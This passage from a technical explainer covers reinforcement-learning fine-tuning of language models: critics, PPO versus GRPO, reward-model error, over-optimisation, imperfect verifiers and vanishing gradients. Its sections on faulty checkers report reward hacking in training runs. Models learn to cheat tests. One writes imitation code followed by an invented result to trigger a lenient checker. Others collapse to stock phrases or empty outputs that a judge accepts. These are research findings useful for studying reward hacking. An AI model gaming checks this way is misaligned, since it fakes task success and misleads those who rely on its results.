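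If the response had a second deciding token near the end, that token would get almost all the credit, and the expected gradient would be biased, pointing in a different direction from the true one. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance because extra rollouts do not remove it and it can lead training to a solution that is not even a local optimum. They also show that λ below 1 causes bias only to the extent that the critic is wrong.

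### How critics go wrong

A critic can be wrong from the start. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a model with PPO and a verifiable reward on competition mathematics. Its responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. They traced this to two habits carried over from RLHF:

- They had initialised the critic from a reward model, which learns to score finished responses and tends to score unfinished ones low. The predictions therefore rose as the text grew, and early tokens got positive advantages whatever they were. This favoured short responses.
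- They had used λ = 0.95 to compute the critic's own training targets, so almost none of the final reward reached the early positions.

The remedy was to train the critic in advance on responses from a frozen model and to compute its targets with λ = 1, while allowing a lower λ for the policy. The score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025) adopted both changes.

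Even with λ = 1 targets, a critic can miss the jumps that make it useful. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, compared a critic's predictions with success rates that they measured by sampling many continuations from the same point. The success rates often changed sharply within a response, while the predictions stayed nearly flat. They attribute this partly to the training target, which is the same at every position of a rollout. For a response with reward R and predictions vₜ that average v̄, the loss splits into two parts:

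average of (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + variance of vₜ within the response

The second part penalises any change in the prediction during the response. With unlimited rollouts, the true success probabilities would still give the lowest loss, so the penalty can explain slow or incomplete learning but not a permanent error. Applying the critic's loss at only three well-separated positions per response reduced the critic's error by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. The policy also improved at both model sizes tested.

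Another remedy is to give the critic information that the policy lacks, such as the reference answer. This is safe at λ = 1 as long as the extra information does not depend on the token being evaluated. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) found that a better-informed critic led to higher rewards than an ordinary one on each of several reasoning tasks. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the critic saw the completed grid. Without the completed grid, a critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a half-filled one.

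### "Back to Basics" and the move away from critics

In early 2024, PPO was the standard algorithm for RLHF. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that its critic addresses high gradient variance, which is hardly a problem in fine-tuning. REINFORCE had failed on text in earlier work, including that of Ranzato and colleagues, because the models started from random or weak parameters. After pretraining and SFT, a model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each position, so its gradients should vary less. Reducing that variance further would then not justify the added bias.

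Their first test varied λ in PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each reduction, to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They then compared algorithms, using GPT-4 to judge whether each model's outputs beat a reference response. The table gives the win rates in per cent.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
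| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with a critic, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

REINFORCE did slightly better than the λ = 1 method even though its baseline was a single running average for all prompts. The critic's token-by-token predictions therefore gave no visible benefit. Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that RLHF can treat a whole response as one action.

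Their responses were short, however. In the Llama dialogue experiment, RLOO's averaged 61 tokens and PPO's only 17. In the example where one token decides the reward, the noise-to-signal ratio with a mean-reward baseline is 60 for a 61-token response and 999 for a 1,000-token response. PPO's very short outputs also resemble the collapse that Yuan and colleagues later traced to a faulty critic, so PPO's low scores may be partly due to its critic working poorly.

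*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that methods without a critic have since become the default, and that a critic typically doubles memory requirements. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that these methods succeed because backpropagation through the attention layers carries information from later tokens back to earlier ones, which is some of what a critic would otherwise do. The argument treats token sampling as approximately continuous. This backward flow can be at most part of the explanation, because it also occurs in SFT and doesn't change the weight on each sampled token.

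### "To Critic Or Not To Critic"

In November 2026, Wei and colleagues reported more than 1,200 training runs that compared PPO with GRPO, 96 of them on language models. They varied the batch size, the length of the task and the reliance on the critic. Their starting point is that a larger batch reduces noise but not bias. They describe a gradient estimator by its noise-to-signal ratio ν and its alignment c, the cosine of the angle between its expected gradient and the true one. For a batch of B rollouts, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is approximately

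c / √(1 + ν/B)

On HalfCheetah, GRPO has c = 1 and a measured ratio ν of 4,032. With 1,024 rollouts, a hypothetical critic-based estimator with c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000 would do better, with a cosine of 0.57 against GRPO's 0.45. The two would be equal at about 4,400 rollouts. With 65,536, GRPO would reach 0.97, while the critic-based estimator could not exceed 0.8. In control tasks, where Wei and colleagues could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes, the formula predicted the measured cosines closely.

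They set λ = 1 − 1/(αT), where T is the response length, so a smaller α means heavier reliance on the critic. For a 1,000-token response, α = 0.1 gives λ = 0.99 and α = 1.5 gives 0.9993. At that length, even their smallest α means less reliance on the critic than the traditional λ = 0.95.

The table lists the batch size from which GRPO outperformed PPO, or from which the two tied after PPO had led with smaller batches. It omits control tasks with 25 actions.

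| Task | Maximum length | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 actions | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 | GRPO from 4 |
| Pendulum | 200 actions | GRPO from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 actions | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 | GRPO from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Mathematics | 4,096 tokens | GRPO from 1,024 | Level from 1,024 | Level from 256 |
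| Terminal tasks | 65,536 tokens | Not tested | Level from 2,048 | Level from 2,048 |

In the terminal tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model ran commands in a sandbox for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests determined the reward. PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points with batches of 128 and 512. With batches of 2,048, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other. In mathematics, the best PPO version led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16.

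The critic's effect on compute use follows the same pattern. On terminal tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512, using 91 GPU-hours to GRPO's 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

These results limit the conclusion of *Back to Basics*. A strong starting model does not make the variance harmless at every batch size, and a critic is worth considering when rollouts are long or resource-intensive. The comparison favours PPO in one respect, because its critics were trained in advance and saw reference answers or grading tests. The results on terminal tasks also come from only one training run per setting. The effect of length is clearest in the control tasks, because the mathematics and terminal tasks differ in many ways besides length.

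### Process rewards

Process rewards add new feedback, whereas a critic redistributes credit for an outcome reward. A grader scores each step of a solution, or each turn of a longer task, and the trainer includes these scores in rₜ. In the one-deciding-token example, a grader that detected the wrong sign could penalise it immediately, 600 tokens before the final answer.

The scores can come from people, from another model or from sampling. With sampling, the model continues the solution several times from the end of each step, and the share of correct continuations estimates the chance of success. Eight continuations per step for a 20-step response require 160 extra generations. Each estimate still has a standard error of about 0.18 when the true chance is 0.5, which is large enough to hide most small improvements.

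Kazemnejad and colleagues used such continuations in place of a critic. They set each step's advantage to the change in the estimated chance of success. Their method beat PPO, RLOO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. It reached the other methods' best accuracy up to three times faster, although each iteration usually took longer. The critics it replaced were barely better than chance at ranking alternative steps.

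Using another model as the grader adds overhead. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, discuss an earlier method for models that process each token in several internal loops. That method converted every intermediate state to text for GPT-4.1 nano to score. Williams and Tureci instead spread the final reward over the loops, which needs no grader but still does not identify which tokens led to the reward.

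A badly designed process reward can change what the model learns to do. Suppose each step that the grader accepts earns 0.1 and a correct final answer earns 1. A correct five-step solution earns 1.5, but a wrong solution padded with 20 acceptable steps earns 2. Rewarding each step for the change in the estimated chance of success avoids this, because the changes add up to the last estimate minus the first, regardless of the number of steps. Schulman and colleagues cite a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues that rewards built from such differences leave the best policy unchanged. The theorem requires that the scoring function stay fixed and give every finished response the same final value.

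The policy can also exploit the grader's mistakes, just as it can exploit a reward model's. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes an experiment with a related risk, in which a frozen critic supplied the only reward. The policy at first outperformed ordinary PPO when the critic's output was used as a continuous score, but it later lost this advantage. It performed about as well as PPO when the score was converted to pass or fail.

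No single method for credit assignment has become standard. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) includes 56 core methods published between January 2024 and July 2026. Later sections cover the effect of process rewards on the number of samples a hard prompt needs, and training on a teacher model's score for each token.

### Recognising a useless critic from the logs

The critic's loss alone is a poor measure of how much the critic has learned. With a 0/1 reward, a critic that always predicts the pass rate p has a loss of p(1 − p). If the policy improves from a pass rate of 0.5 to 0.9, this loss falls from 0.25 to 0.09 even though the critic has learned nothing about individual tokens.

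Explained variance corrects for this by comparing the critic's errors with the spread of the rewards:

explained variance = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and zero means the critic does no better than a constant. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, show that a critic with negative explained variance makes the advantages noisier than subtracting the mean reward would. In their PPO run on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, explained variance stayed low for about 150 steps. During that time the gradients were unusually large, and the success rate was low and unstable. Adding random noise to a trained critic also made the policy worse, which supports a causal link. (*VAPO* and Yuan and colleagues both advise training the critic until its loss and explained variance are low, but with this definition explained variance should be high.)

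A positive explained variance can still mislead if the batch mixes easy and hard prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.9 and half 0.1. A critic that predicts each prompt's pass rate throughout the response has an explained variance of 0.64, yet a group baseline would provide the same information. When explained variance is computed separately for each prompt, this critic's score drops to zero. Explained variance should also rise towards the end of a response. Near the beginning, even an ideal critic may score zero, because good and bad rollouts don't yet differ.

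Three other measurements help to locate the fault:

- **The average advantage at each token position.** It should be near zero throughout. Positive values at the start and shrinking responses point to the bias that Yuan and colleagues found.
- **The spread of predictions within a response.** In the PPO run of Li, Yan and colleagues, the critic became better at separating correct responses from wrong ones while its predictions varied less within each response.
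- **The success rate of repeated continuations from a few fixed points.** This is too expensive for every step, but it is the only one of these checks that shows whether a flat prediction is a mistake.

A trainer who finds that the critic is poor can set λ to 1, which removes the bias, or stop using the critic's predictions until they improve. Pan and colleagues automate the second option by switching to the group's mean reward whenever explained variance is zero or negative. On Sokoban, this raised the best success rate to 60.4%, from 31.4% with PPO and 15.6% with GRPO. On mathematics, it reached 41.6%, compared with 37.3% for PPO and 37.9% for GRPO, but that test had only 32 problems, so the smaller difference could be due to chance.

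## Checking the reward itself for error

Baselines, larger batches and critics help a trainer find the direction that raises the reward, but they can't correct a reward that is higher for the wrong responses. Random error in the reward varies between rollouts and averages to zero for each response, so it adds variance without changing the expected gradient. Systematic error makes the reward for the same response too high or too low every time, which changes the expected gradient.

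### Both errors on the four answers

With graded rewards of 1.0 for Jupiter, 0.4 for Saturn, 0.2 for Neptune and 0 for Mars, the expected gradient on the planet question was (0.062, 0.012, −0.036, −0.038). Suppose a coin toss now raises or lowers each rollout's reward by 0.5. The reward for "Saturn" is then 0.9 half the time and −0.1 the other half. Its average is still 0.4, and the expected gradient stays the same. With the mean reward as the baseline, the noise-to-signal ratio rises from 9.6 to about 31, which the trainer can offset with a little over three times as many rollouts.

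Suppose instead that the reward model always gives Saturn 1.2, perhaps because annotators enjoyed answers that mention its rings. The expected gradient becomes (0.014, 0.204, −0.132, −0.086). Nearly all the increase goes to Saturn's logit, and Jupiter's logit starts to fall once the mean reward passes 1.0. More rollouts make the estimate of this gradient more precise, but they don't correct its direction. The noise-to-signal ratio is about 2, far lower than with the correct rewards, so a trainer who measured only sampling noise would prefer the faulty reward.

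Wrong labels in SFT behave differently. If 10% of the reference answers to this question name Saturn, the average supervised gradient is

(0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) − (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) = (0.8, −0.5, −0.2, −0.1)

which still raises Jupiter and lowers Saturn. It reaches zero when the model answers "Jupiter" 90% of the time and "Saturn" 10% of the time. The model copies the error rate of the dataset and goes no further, because its own answers never enter the data. Under the faulty reward, every "Saturn" makes the next one more likely. SFT has no protection if all the references name Saturn, but the trainer can at least find that fault by reading the dataset. A reward model's worst errors may concern responses that nobody has written yet.

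Bad demonstrations can still make a model more likely to exploit a reward error later. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty automatic checks. In one study, six models learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which cheated the tests. Two of the models began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

### How comparisons become a score

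The reward model's loss in the InstructGPT recipe comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a score r and assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) ) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The gap between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds. If nine annotators in ten prefer "Jupiter" to "Saturn", the gap is log 9, or 2.2. If three in four prefer "Saturn" to "Mars", the gap is log 3, or 1.1. The model predicts that people will prefer "Jupiter" to "Mars" at odds of 27 to 1, although nobody has compared the two. Such predictions are reliable only if one scale underlies everyone's choices.

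Careless mistakes shrink the gaps between reward scores without changing their order. If annotators click the wrong button 20% of the time, the 90% preference for "Jupiter" appears as 74% and the gap falls from 2.2 to about 1.0. Differences of taste can change which answers score higher. If 70% of annotators like long answers, the reward model scores long answers higher, and reinforcement learning trains the model to give them even to users who don't like them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many disagreements between annotators to length, format, personal taste and the handling of refusals.

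Human annotators agreed with one another about 80% of the time on answers to legal questions in *LegalRewardBench* (2026) and on 300 pairs of model responses in *TaP* (2025). In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators judged 120 pairs and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other preferred one of the pair.

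People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 of their own comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. They did so in 74% of the comparisons where they had first called one response much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better.

If two labels are each wrong with the same probability, independently, then 80% agreement implies that about 11% of labels are wrong, and 68% implies 20%. This calculation ignores ties and differences of taste, but it shows why a reward model can't be expected to match single human labels much more than 80% to 90% of the time. Better tools can raise this limit. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models working under human guidance reproduced human-verified labels 77% to 93% of the time and did better than people working without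 such help, especially on objective tasks.

### How accurate reward models are

In RewardBench, an older test, a reward model picks the better of two responses. The top accuracy listed in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) is 93.6%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test where most items have one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. The best of more than 100 models scored 84.1% overall, with 96.7% on safety but only 66.3% on judging whether a response followed a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter. Personal preferences are even harder to judge. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, existing reward models agreed with users on 58.8% of pairs, even though the test kept only clear preferences.

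A high score on such a test doesn't guarantee good training. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, and benchmark accuracy predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87. They then ran PPO with 17 reward models. Those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, while some of the top scorers failed to improve the policy because they had been built from a different base model. (An accurate reward model can also give responses nearly equal scores, a problem for the next section.)

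It is difficult for a reward model to stay accurate during reinforcement learning because training keeps changing the responses it has to score. Chaudhari and colleagues use the term misgeneralisation for the resulting fault, in which a network fitted to limited feedback gives wrong scores to inputs unlike those it was trained on. Reinforcement learning then favours the responses whose scores these errors inflate most.

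### Over-optimisation

The usual symptom is that the reward model's score, the proxy reward, keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with an artificial judge, since human labels would have cost too much. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" reward. It labelled pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of those labels. PPO then maximised the proxy. The gold reward, measured from the starting model, followed the curve

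R = d ( a − b log d ), with d = √KL

where KL is the divergence of the policy from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1, for instance, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20, so a slightly better reward model can tolerate much more optimisation. Larger proxies and more data both gave higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

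The fault also occurs outside policy gradient methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

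√ min( log M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The reasoning treats training as a choice among responses whose true rewards follow a bell curve. The best of n such responses exceeds the average by about √(2 log n) standard deviations, and M comparisons can inform the choice among at most 2M responses. Choosing the best of n also uses up a KL divergence of nearly log n. The smaller of the two limits decides the gain.

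The data-scaling experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, increases √log M by only 40%.

Random label noise had little effect on this pattern. When Aouad and colleagues drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, 33.6% of them changed, but √log M still explained about 95% or more of the variation. Because the noise was random by design, the result provides little evidence about errors that human annotators share. The study also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

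### Imperfect verifiers

A verifier can accept a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Random errors in a 0/1 reward can't average to zero, because a 1 can only become a 0 and a 0 can only become a 1. They still do limited harm. If the checker accepts wrong responses at rate f₊ and rejects correct ones at rate f₋, the average reward for a response whose true reward is r is

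f₊ + J r, with J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

The constant f₊ does not change the expected gradient, but the factor J shrinks it. On the planet question, a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones has J = 0.7. The expected gradient then points in the same direction but is 70% as long, and the noise-to-signal ratio rises from 7.5 to about 18.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how J affects training with GRPO. If J is positive, the model still approaches perfect accuracy, but more slowly. If J is zero, it drifts, and if J is negative, it unlearns the task. In their runs on Python problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, the direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. Even when J is positive, a finite run may end with lower accuracy than a run with a clean checker. In figures that Gupta and Joshi collect from these experiments, accuracy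 was 20.8% with a clean checker. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

Reward errors can also do more harm when they strike individual rollouts than when they invert a whole group. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 programming problems and corrupted the test results. When they inverted the results for whole groups of rollouts with probability 20%, performance fell by no more than one percentage point on average, and at 30% it fell by about two. Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so at 20% the average advantage is (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.6 times the clean one. Errors in individual rollouts or tests lowered performance by about 4 points at a 10% rate, because they also scrambled the ranking within each group. When a language model judged the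 code instead, the best validation reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with real tests.

Systematic errors can do much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a checker for long sums. Gupta and Joshi report the pass rates below.

| Checker | Final pass rate |
|---|---|
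| Correct | 85.6% |
| Also accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Also accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

When the trigger was "Certainly", the model began its answers with the word and still did the arithmetic, but it stopped improving once nearly every response earned full reward. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how often the model produces the trigger at the start and whether responses containing it tend to be better or worse than average.

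A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the results of training. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. A checker that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed training, because Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the task. Using a correct checker on every tenth step largely removed the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

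Faults of this kind occur naturally. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language model as judge in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to empty responses that the judge accepted. The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey use a Qwen model.

### What the KL penalty does, and its price

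The KL penalty limits how far the policy can go in pursuit of such errors. For a fixed reward, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. An error of size e in the score therefore multiplies the response's odds by exp(e/β). At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, overrating a response by 0.1 would multiply its odds by about 148 if training reached this optimum. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026), Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues prove for a simplified network that lowering β increases reward but also amplifies the reward model's errors, which limits how low β can usefully go.

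The table uses the planet question to show both sides of the trade-off. It applies the formula to the faulty reward, which gives Saturn 1.2 instead of 0.4. The last column shows the true reward at the same β if the reward model were correct.

| β | P(Jupiter) | KL | Proxy reward | True reward | True reward, correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
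| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.04 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.13 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 1.18 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.99 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down. The true reward rises at first, because the faulty reward still ranks Neptune and Mars correctly, and then falls as "Saturn" replaces "Jupiter". Stopping at β = 0.5 avoids that fall, but with a correct reward model, stopping there would miss almost half of the attainable reward.

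With the penalty, random verifier error permanently lowers the pass rate that training can reach, rather than only slowing training. With a 0/1 reward, a starting pass rate of 10% and β = 0.25, the optimal policy has a pass rate of 86%. If J is 0.7, the exponent shrinks from 1/β to 0.7/β and the optimal policy's pass rate drops to 65%.

In practice, the penalty may have little benefit over stopping training early. Gao and colleagues varied its strength and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model. At the same KL distance from that model, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

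### Checks to run

People can test a reward model by comparing responses from the current policy with responses from the starting model, on prompts that neither the policy nor the reward model has trained on. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the reward model's score gaps into a predicted win rate. If the predicted rate is 73% and people prefer the new responses 50% of the time, the apparent gain is an error in the reward. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of the observed win rate is about 2.5 percentage points. The test needs repeating during training because accuracy on the starting model's responses doesn't carry over to later ones. For a verifier, checking a sample of accepted and rejected rollouts by hand gives estimates of both error rates.

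One way to check a reward model is to train a second one on different comparisons, keep it out of the policy's gradient updates, and watch for the point where its score stops following the first model's. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than disagreement. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which nine leading language-model judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that even ensembles of reward models have blind spots that a policy can exploit. Scoring an empty response, a single colon and a stock opening phrase is another check that takes almost no compute.

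The proxy reward, the second model's score and the human win rate can be plotted against the KL divergence, estimated from fresh rollouts at each checkpoint. If the proxy reward rises while the other two fall, the remedy is to go back to the checkpoint where those two peaked and collect new comparisons on the policy's recent responses before training further. Each training method needs its own plots, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n selection for the same gain in reward.

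## Keeping the reward gradient from vanishing

Even an accurate reward gives a policy little to learn from if nearly all the responses it is likely to write get the same score. On the planet question, the supervised push on the correct logit was 1 − p, where p is the pass rate. The expected reward-based push was p(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. This does no harm near a pass rate of 1, because the model has little left to learn. Near 0, the model has the most to learn, but the expected reward is almost flat, so the reward-based push is weak while the supervised push is at its strongest.

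Removing the sampling noise does not solve the problem. The table gives the approximate number of steps needed to reach a pass rate of 50%, assuming two possible answers, exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.01 applied directly to the logits.

| Starting pass rate | SFT | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 150 | 660 |
| 1% | 280 | 5,400 |
| 0.1% | 400 | 51,000 |
| 0.01% | 510 | 500,000 |

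Each tenfold drop in the starting pass rate adds roughly 120 steps to SFT but multiplies the reward-based count by eight to ten.

The expected reward gradient easily becomes very small for long responses. If only one 50-token response is correct and the model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.9, the pass rate is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The SFT gradient on each correct token's logit is 0.1, while the expected reward gradient is about 0.0005. Raising every token's probability to 0.95 would lift the pass rate to 7.7%, so modest progress in SFT can make a large difference to the reinforcement learning that follows.

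### Groups with identical rewards

In GRPO and RLOO, a group in which all the rewards are equal produces no reward gradient. With a 0/1 reward and G responses, the probability of such a group is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

| Pass rate | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96% | 92% | 73% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |

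Real prompt collections contain many prompts that are too easy or too hard for the model. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, sampled eight answers from Qwen3-1.7B to each of 37,970 mathematics problems. The model got all eight wrong on 34.3% of the problems and all eight right on 17.1%. During training on randomly chosen problems, the share of groups in which every response received the same reward was 62% with 4 responses per problem, 48% with 8, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32. Each doubling of the group size reduced this share by only about a fifth, because most of these groups came from problems that the model almost never or almost always solved.

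Reward models return continuous scores, so exact ties are rare in RLHF. The equivalent problem is a group whose scores are very close together.

### Reward variance and the size of the gradient

With the mean reward r̄ as the baseline, the expected gradient is

∇J = E[ (r − r̄) ∇log π(y | x) ]

If nearly every response has a reward close to the mean, nearly every term in this average is small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward times the root-mean-square length of the score vector.

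Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, identified this as an obstacle to training language models. Their theorem bounds the gradient for a prompt by

6 L γ σ^(2/3)

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward, L is the response length and γ measures how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. The mean reward does not appear, so a prompt whose likely responses all score 0.2 can have as small a gradient as one whose likely responses all score 0.9. They prove a similar result for PPO. The supervised gradient has no such limit and need not vanish until its loss is close to the minimum.

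Optimisers such as Adam do not correct this, because they rescale the whole batch's gradient and not each prompt's share of it.

Razin and colleagues tested the effect on seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base, two small older models. Three of the datasets had many prompts with a low mean reward and almost no spread in reward. PPO did worse relative to SFT on datasets with more of these prompts. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 with PPO and 0.05 with SFT.

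Poor exploration could also explain those results, so they built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded a label outside that set for some examples. Reward-based training still could not reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while SFT quickly reached the maximum. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time needed grows at least as 1/σ² with rewards but only as log(1/σ) with labels, matching the pattern in the table of steps above.

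### Why a more accurate reward model can train more slowly

A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it ranks responses, but the gradient also depends on the gaps between their scores. For example, a reward model that scores Jupiter 0.42, Saturn 0.40, Neptune 0.39 and Mars 0.38 ranks all six pairs correctly, but its expected gradient pushes Jupiter's logit by only 0.0022. A second model that scores them 1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 ranks the three wrong answers in reverse, yet its expected gradient pushes Jupiter's logit by 0.086, 39 times as far.

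Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the average reward variance. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this bound tenfold. The result assumes exact gradients and very small steps. They also show that, when each response has its own logit, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast.

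They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with RLOO. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward, and they trained five other reward models on its preferences. They also made a perfectly accurate reward function with low variance by shrinking the gaps between responses' true rewards without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale. The table shows four of the seven reward functions, with accuracy measured on the policy's own responses.

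| Reward | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell, as in the over-optimisation experiments of the previous section. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with a combined measure of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only a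 handful of reward functions, one of which was designed to have low variance, so they show that accuracy is insufficient but not that it is harmful.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models. One of the four produced the highest variance for every policy and the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest true improvement. Anyone choosing a reward model therefore needs to check both its accuracy and the variance of its scores on samples from the policy being trained.

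Rescaling the scores is only a partial fix. Multiplying them all by a constant doesn't help if the gaps between them are wide on some prompts and narrow on others. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation evens out the gaps across prompts, but it also magnifies the reward model's errors where the true gaps are narrow.

### How the starting model limits training

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculate how much feedback is needed to reach a given error rate ε. They make the strong assumptions that only the model's last layer, which is linear, learns and that each prompt has exactly one correct response, with N tokens from a vocabulary of k. They also assume that some setting of the weights scores every correct token at least a margin γ above the alternatives, given the correct tokens before it. A larger margin makes the task easier.

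| Feedback | Amount needed, ignoring logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples | 1/(γ²ε) |
| Outcome rewards | (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² |
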